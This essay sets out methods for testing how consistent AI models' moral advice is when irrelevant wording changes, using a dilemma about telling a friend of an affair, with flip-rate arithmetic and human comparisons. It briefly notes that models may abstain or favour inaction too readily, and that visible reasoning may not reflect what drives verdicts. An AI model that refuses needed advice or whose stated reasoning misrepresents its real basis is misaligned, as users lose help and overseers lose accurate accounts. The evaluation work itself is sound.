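Immediate moral answers are worth testing as well as reasoned ones, even though developers can have their models reason before giving moral advice. Anthropic wants its Claude models to have good immediate judgment too. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends the models to have, Anthropic writes that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its ethical practice. It wants Claude to be "reasonable and rigorous" when thinking explicitly about ethics, but also "intuitively sensitive" to many considerations and able to weigh them "swiftly and sensibly" in live decisions. Anthropic seems to have in mind something like Railton's experienced nurse, who often judges well before she can say why.

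*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, is less confident about intuition. It argues that both ethicists and ordinary people go badly wrong about scale, economics and long-term strategy, though it considers a blend of everyone's intuitions better than most alternatives. If that is right, a test made up of quarrels between friends could make a model's immediate judgments look more reliable than they are, so testers should include some questions about large numbers and indirect effects.

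Anthropic also lets Claude explore ideas freely while it reasons, but requires that its final answer not contradict its completed reasoning and that its visible reasoning reflect what actually drives its behaviour. Experiments on the causes of models' verdicts suggest that this standard is hard to meet.

The *Model Spec* (2025) is the corresponding document for OpenAI's models. The guidance on avoiding mistakes in its October 2025 version relies on explicit thought, though it concerns mistakes in general rather than moral intuition. OpenAI wants the assistant to reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, try to avoid errors of fact and reasoning, and express uncertainty.

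These documents are statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. They can still help a tester decide what to measure. A company that wants its model's quick judgments to be sensible should want to know how they compare with the model's reasoned ones.

### Building the test

Suppose a tester asks a model whether Mia should tell her friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. The tester should first ask exactly the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, to find the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. Huang treats the model's version, the request settings and the date as part of what the experimenter is measuring, which is wise because a company can change the software around a model without announcing it. Some developers provide the probability of each possible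 first word, as in the experiments by Wasson and colleagues. The tester can then use these probabilities to measure how much an immediate answer varies without repeating the question, but this doesn't work for an answer that follows reasoning.

The next step is to vary features that should make no difference, such as Mia's name, the day of the week, whether the question is about telling or keeping quiet, and which option comes first. Two versions of each feature give 16 combinations, and it is best to test them all, because changing one feature at a time would miss effects that appear only in combination. Huang's crossed design showed how easily a tester can mistake a lean towards a word for a lean towards a position. A crossed test would also provide evidence about how irrelevant factors combine, which research on people has largely left open. Any single rewording may have its own quirks,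 so Huang used 12 matched pairs of wordings for each dilemma.

Several people should compare the versions and say whether any difference between them could matter morally. For instance, "he is seeing someone" may suggest less certainty than "he is sleeping with someone", and a careful adviser might respond to that. The reviewers should do this before they see the model's answers, because once a verdict has changed, it is easy to think of a reason why it should have. Two reviewers are probably too few, since the two who checked the rewritten Reddit posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva mostly noticed problems in different posts. Where reviewers disagree about whether a difference matters, the tester can report those results separately.

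The test should also include changes that ought to affect the verdict. Otherwise a model that always recommended keeping quiet would get a perfect score for stability. For example, Mia might have heard about the affair from a known liar, or her friend might once have said she would never want to know. Before the test, the reviewers should predict which way each change ought to move the answer. If support for telling falls from 80 to 30 percent when the source is a liar, but by only 2 points when the day changes from Monday to Tuesday, the model is responding to the right things. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues test whether models can pick out the relevant features from irrelevant details and notice when information is missing. Mia's story leaves out how she found out, so a model should get credit for asking.

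The tester should put every version to the model with its reasoning mode off and again with it on, and keep the two sets of results separate. The tester should also record the reasoning, or at least its length, because a model often writes none even when its settings allow it. Reasoning can add noise, because the model may write different reasoning each time. Where the software permits, the tester can hold one piece of reasoning fixed and ask for the verdict repeatedly. If the verdict hardly varies when the reasoning is fixed but varies a lot when the reasoning changes, the noise comes from the reasoning rather than the final step.

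Finally, the tester should compare forced choices with free text. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they wrote a short reply or chose from a list of options. Free text is closer to what someone in Mia's position would get, but somebody has to classify the replies, and that introduces errors. Huang had a model classify them, with separate categories for refusals and "no clear commitment". Without those categories, noncommittal replies can be mistaken for changes of answer. Huang also checked the classifying model by changing its labels and their order and by repeating its judgments.

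A model may also do badly on forced choices because it can't follow the format. Oh and Demberg attributed part of LLaMa2-7B-chat's poor performance to this, whereas larger models understood the task. A few questions with obvious answers, in the same format as the moral ones, would reveal the problem.

### Separating the effect of wording from noise

Suppose the model's probability of answering that Mia should tell her friend is 0.9 under wording A and 0.7 under wording B. If the tester collects one answer to each wording, the answers will differ when only one favors telling. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the flip rate is 34 percent.

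Most of this variation is noise. Two answers to wording A will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and two answers to wording B with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Repeating the same wording therefore changes the answer 30 percent of the time on average, and switching between the wordings adds only 4 percentage points.

The excess equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, the flip rate across wordings is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the average flip rate within a wording is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first gives *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)². This assumes that the answers are independent, which is reasonable for separate conversations with a model.

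The raw flip rate therefore overstates the effect of the wording, but the excess understates it, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and treat its response as a policy. If 1,000 people ask about Mia's situation in wording A, about 900 will hear that she should tell her friend. If they use wording B, about 700 will. About 200 people lose that advice because of the wording, so the tester should also report the shift of 20 percentage points.

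The table compares four imaginary models. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Approval under A | Approval under B | Flips between wordings | Flips within a wording | Excess | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking by raw flip rate would reflect how close each model is to indifference more than how easily the wording sways it. The wording affects the first three models equally, yet their flip rates are 34, 52 and 20 percent. The wording has no effect on the fourth model, which has the second-highest flip rate.

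The average shift can also mislead when a test covers many dilemmas. If wording A raises approval by 20 points on half of them and lowers it by 20 points on the other half, the average shift is zero. The excess can't cancel out like this, because it is 4 points (0.04) on every dilemma. Its square root, 0.2, gives the typical size of the shift, 20 points. For questions with more than two possible verdicts, such as who is to blame in a quarrel, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between each verdict's probabilities under the two wordings.

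These estimates need many answers. With 100 answers to each wording, the margin of error on the 20-point shift is about 11 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 460 answers to each. Squaring the observed difference also overestimates the excess when samples are small. With ten answers to each wording, it would give 7 points on average instead of 4, because chance differences become positive when squared. The tester can avoid this bias by computing both flip rates from pairs of answers, never pairing an answer with itself, and then subtracting.

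A good report would include the average approval rate, the rate under each wording, and how much the answers vary within each wording. The average alone would not distinguish the first model in the table, which averages 80 percent, from one that approves 80 percent of the time under every wording.

### Adapting the procedure to people

People remember the question, so asking one person about Mia 100 times would not give independent answers. An experimenter can instead ask many people twice each and apply the same arithmetic to the group.

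Participants would answer in two sessions a week or two apart. The experimenter would randomly assign them to see wording A both times, wording B both times, A and then B, or B and then A. The first two groups give the noise floor for people, and the other two give the flip rate across wordings. The difference between these rates estimates the squared shift in each person's probability of approving, averaged across people, even though two answers are too few to measure any one person's probability.

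Suppose 14 percent of people change their verdict when the wording stays the same and 20 percent do when it changes. The first figure is about the rate at which people reversed their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas after a week. The 6-point difference corresponds to a typical shift of about 24 percentage points in a person's probability of approving. Reliably detecting that difference on a single dilemma would take roughly 600 people who see the same wording twice and 600 who see different wordings. Asking each person about several dilemmas would reduce the number of people needed.

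Memory can still distort the result. People are more likely to recognise a question when it is worded identically, so they may repeat their answers more often in the first two groups, which would make the wording look more influential than it is. Changing names and surface details in the second session for all four groups should reduce this problem. A longer delay would also help, although it gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons. Such changes should be about equally common in every group, so they would raise the noise floor without biasing the difference much.

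Each participant should also get the dilemmas in a random order. This doesn't remove order effects, but it spreads them evenly over the wordings. No earlier case can have influenced a participant's answer to the first dilemma, so comparing first answers between groups gives an estimate of the average effect of wording that is free of order effects. Participants' repeated answers show how many of them the wording affects.

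Immediate and reasoned judgments should come from separate groups of people, such as one that answers under a deadline and one that has to wait before answering. The experimenter should record response times to check that the deadline actually made people faster. Response times are a much cruder measure of reasoning than a model's reasoning text, because a person who takes 40 seconds may be thinking hard, rereading the story or doing something else.

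### Human verdicts as an answer key

Researchers often score a model by how well it agrees with people, so the answers they count as correct reflect how people were asked the questions. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, for example, most people chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. A researcher who took the majority's choice as correct would mark the sure programme correct under the first description and the gamble correct under the second. A model that always chose the sure programme would then score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, while a model that switched with the majority would score 100 percent on both.

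Noise limits how well any model can match individual answers. Suppose 14 percent of people's answers to a yes-or-no question change when they are asked again. If everyone were equally likely to change their answer, each person would give their usual answer about 92 percent of the time, so even a model that knew everyone's usual answer could match only about 92 percent of the recorded ones. If some people waver more than others, the limit is lower. Taking the majority verdict of a large sample removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording that pushes most people in the same direction.

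Testers must also decide whose verdicts to use as the answer key. May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it seemed "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' average judgment, casually formed, is more reliable than Appiah's. He is right that popularity among hurried raters is poor evidence of quality. But order and wording affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, so an answer key made by one expert would have its own errors. An expert's main advantage may be that they can give arguments others can check.

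An answer key based on a single population can also hide disagreement between cultures. A paper by Dillion and colleagues, mentioned in Scientific American, cites earlier findings that models are less morally aligned with non-Western populations. A test would not detect this weaker alignment if its answer key came only from people in the West.

Human verdicts are still useful if the tester is clear about their purpose. They are the right standard for predicting what people will accept, provided the model has to match the spread of opinion and not just the majority. If people split 55 to 45, it makes little sense to mark the minority answer wrong. As a standard of accuracy, human verdicts are most convincing when nearly everyone agrees, across several wordings and cultures, and again a week later. The cases that meet this standard are mostly easy, so they can show that a model makes gross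 mistakes but not that it judges hard cases well.

### What to do with an unstable answer

If a model's answer changes with the wording, its developer or user could average the answers, report a range, have the model abstain, or ask a person to review the case. The best choice depends partly on why the answer changes.

Averaging reduces random noise and takes little compute. Asking the model 11 times and taking the majority verdict makes the result much more predictable when the model leans clearly one way. But repeating a single wording can amplify the effect of that wording. If the model approves 60 percent of the time under wording A and 40 percent under B, a majority of 11 answers will approve about 75 percent of the time under A and 25 percent under B, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 50. It is therefore better to average across wordings, with each irrelevant feature balanced.

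Averaging a model's answers across different wordings of a question shows only which way the model leans. It doesn't correct an error that all the wordings share, and it can make a weak preference look like a firm verdict. Averaging across cases that differ morally is worse, because it can produce a ranking of values that the model never follows in any actual set of choices.

A range of 70 to 90 percent approval across wordings is more informative to a developer than an average of 80 percent alone. A range isn't much help to Mia, though, since she has to either speak or stay silent. She might also misread 80 percent as the chance that telling her friend is right, when it is only how often the model recommends it. It may be more useful to tell her that the case is close and what the answer depends on.

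Anthropic wants Claude's expressed confidence to match the evidence, and a tester can check part of this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in models' explanations. A similar count could show whether a model hedges more on the questions where its verdicts vary. If a model writes "clearly" when it favours telling under one wording and again when it opposes telling under another, it is overconfident in at least one of those answers.

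Abstaining avoids giving someone a verdict that might depend on which option came first. It makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and irreversible and somebody better placed can decide. However, a person who needed advice gets none, and abstaining often favours leaving things as they are, which several models already favour too strongly. Anthropic describes deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", but it allows Claude to decline to share an opinion, and saying openly that one's judgment is unsettled is neither vague nor cowardly. Abstention can be as sensitive to wording as any other answer, so a tester should check whether a model abstains under one wording and gives a confident verdict under another.

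Asking a clarifying question is sometimes better than abstaining. If the model's answers vary because it makes different assumptions about how Mia knows of the affair, asking her how she knows would resolve the matter. Asking would not help if the answers vary because the model tends to pick the first option.

Human review is the natural choice for decisions such as allocating organs, where someone should be accountable for the outcome. It is slow and expensive, and the reviewer's judgment is also subject to noise and framing effects. The reviewer should read the facts in both wordings and judge the case before seeing the model's answer, since a reviewer who sees the answer first may simply agree with it. For the hardest cases, two reviewers could judge separately and discuss their reasons if they disagree.

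High-stakes work governed by an agreed protocol may not need a fresh moral judgment for each case. Wasson and colleagues point out that such work may call for a single ordering of priorities, applied consistently. A hospital could debate that ordering in advance and publish it, and patients could challenge it. The ordering might still be wrong, and a fixed rule will handle some unusual cases badly, so staff would need a way to depart from it and record why. But two patients with the same claim would get the same answer, even if the people entering their details described them differently.
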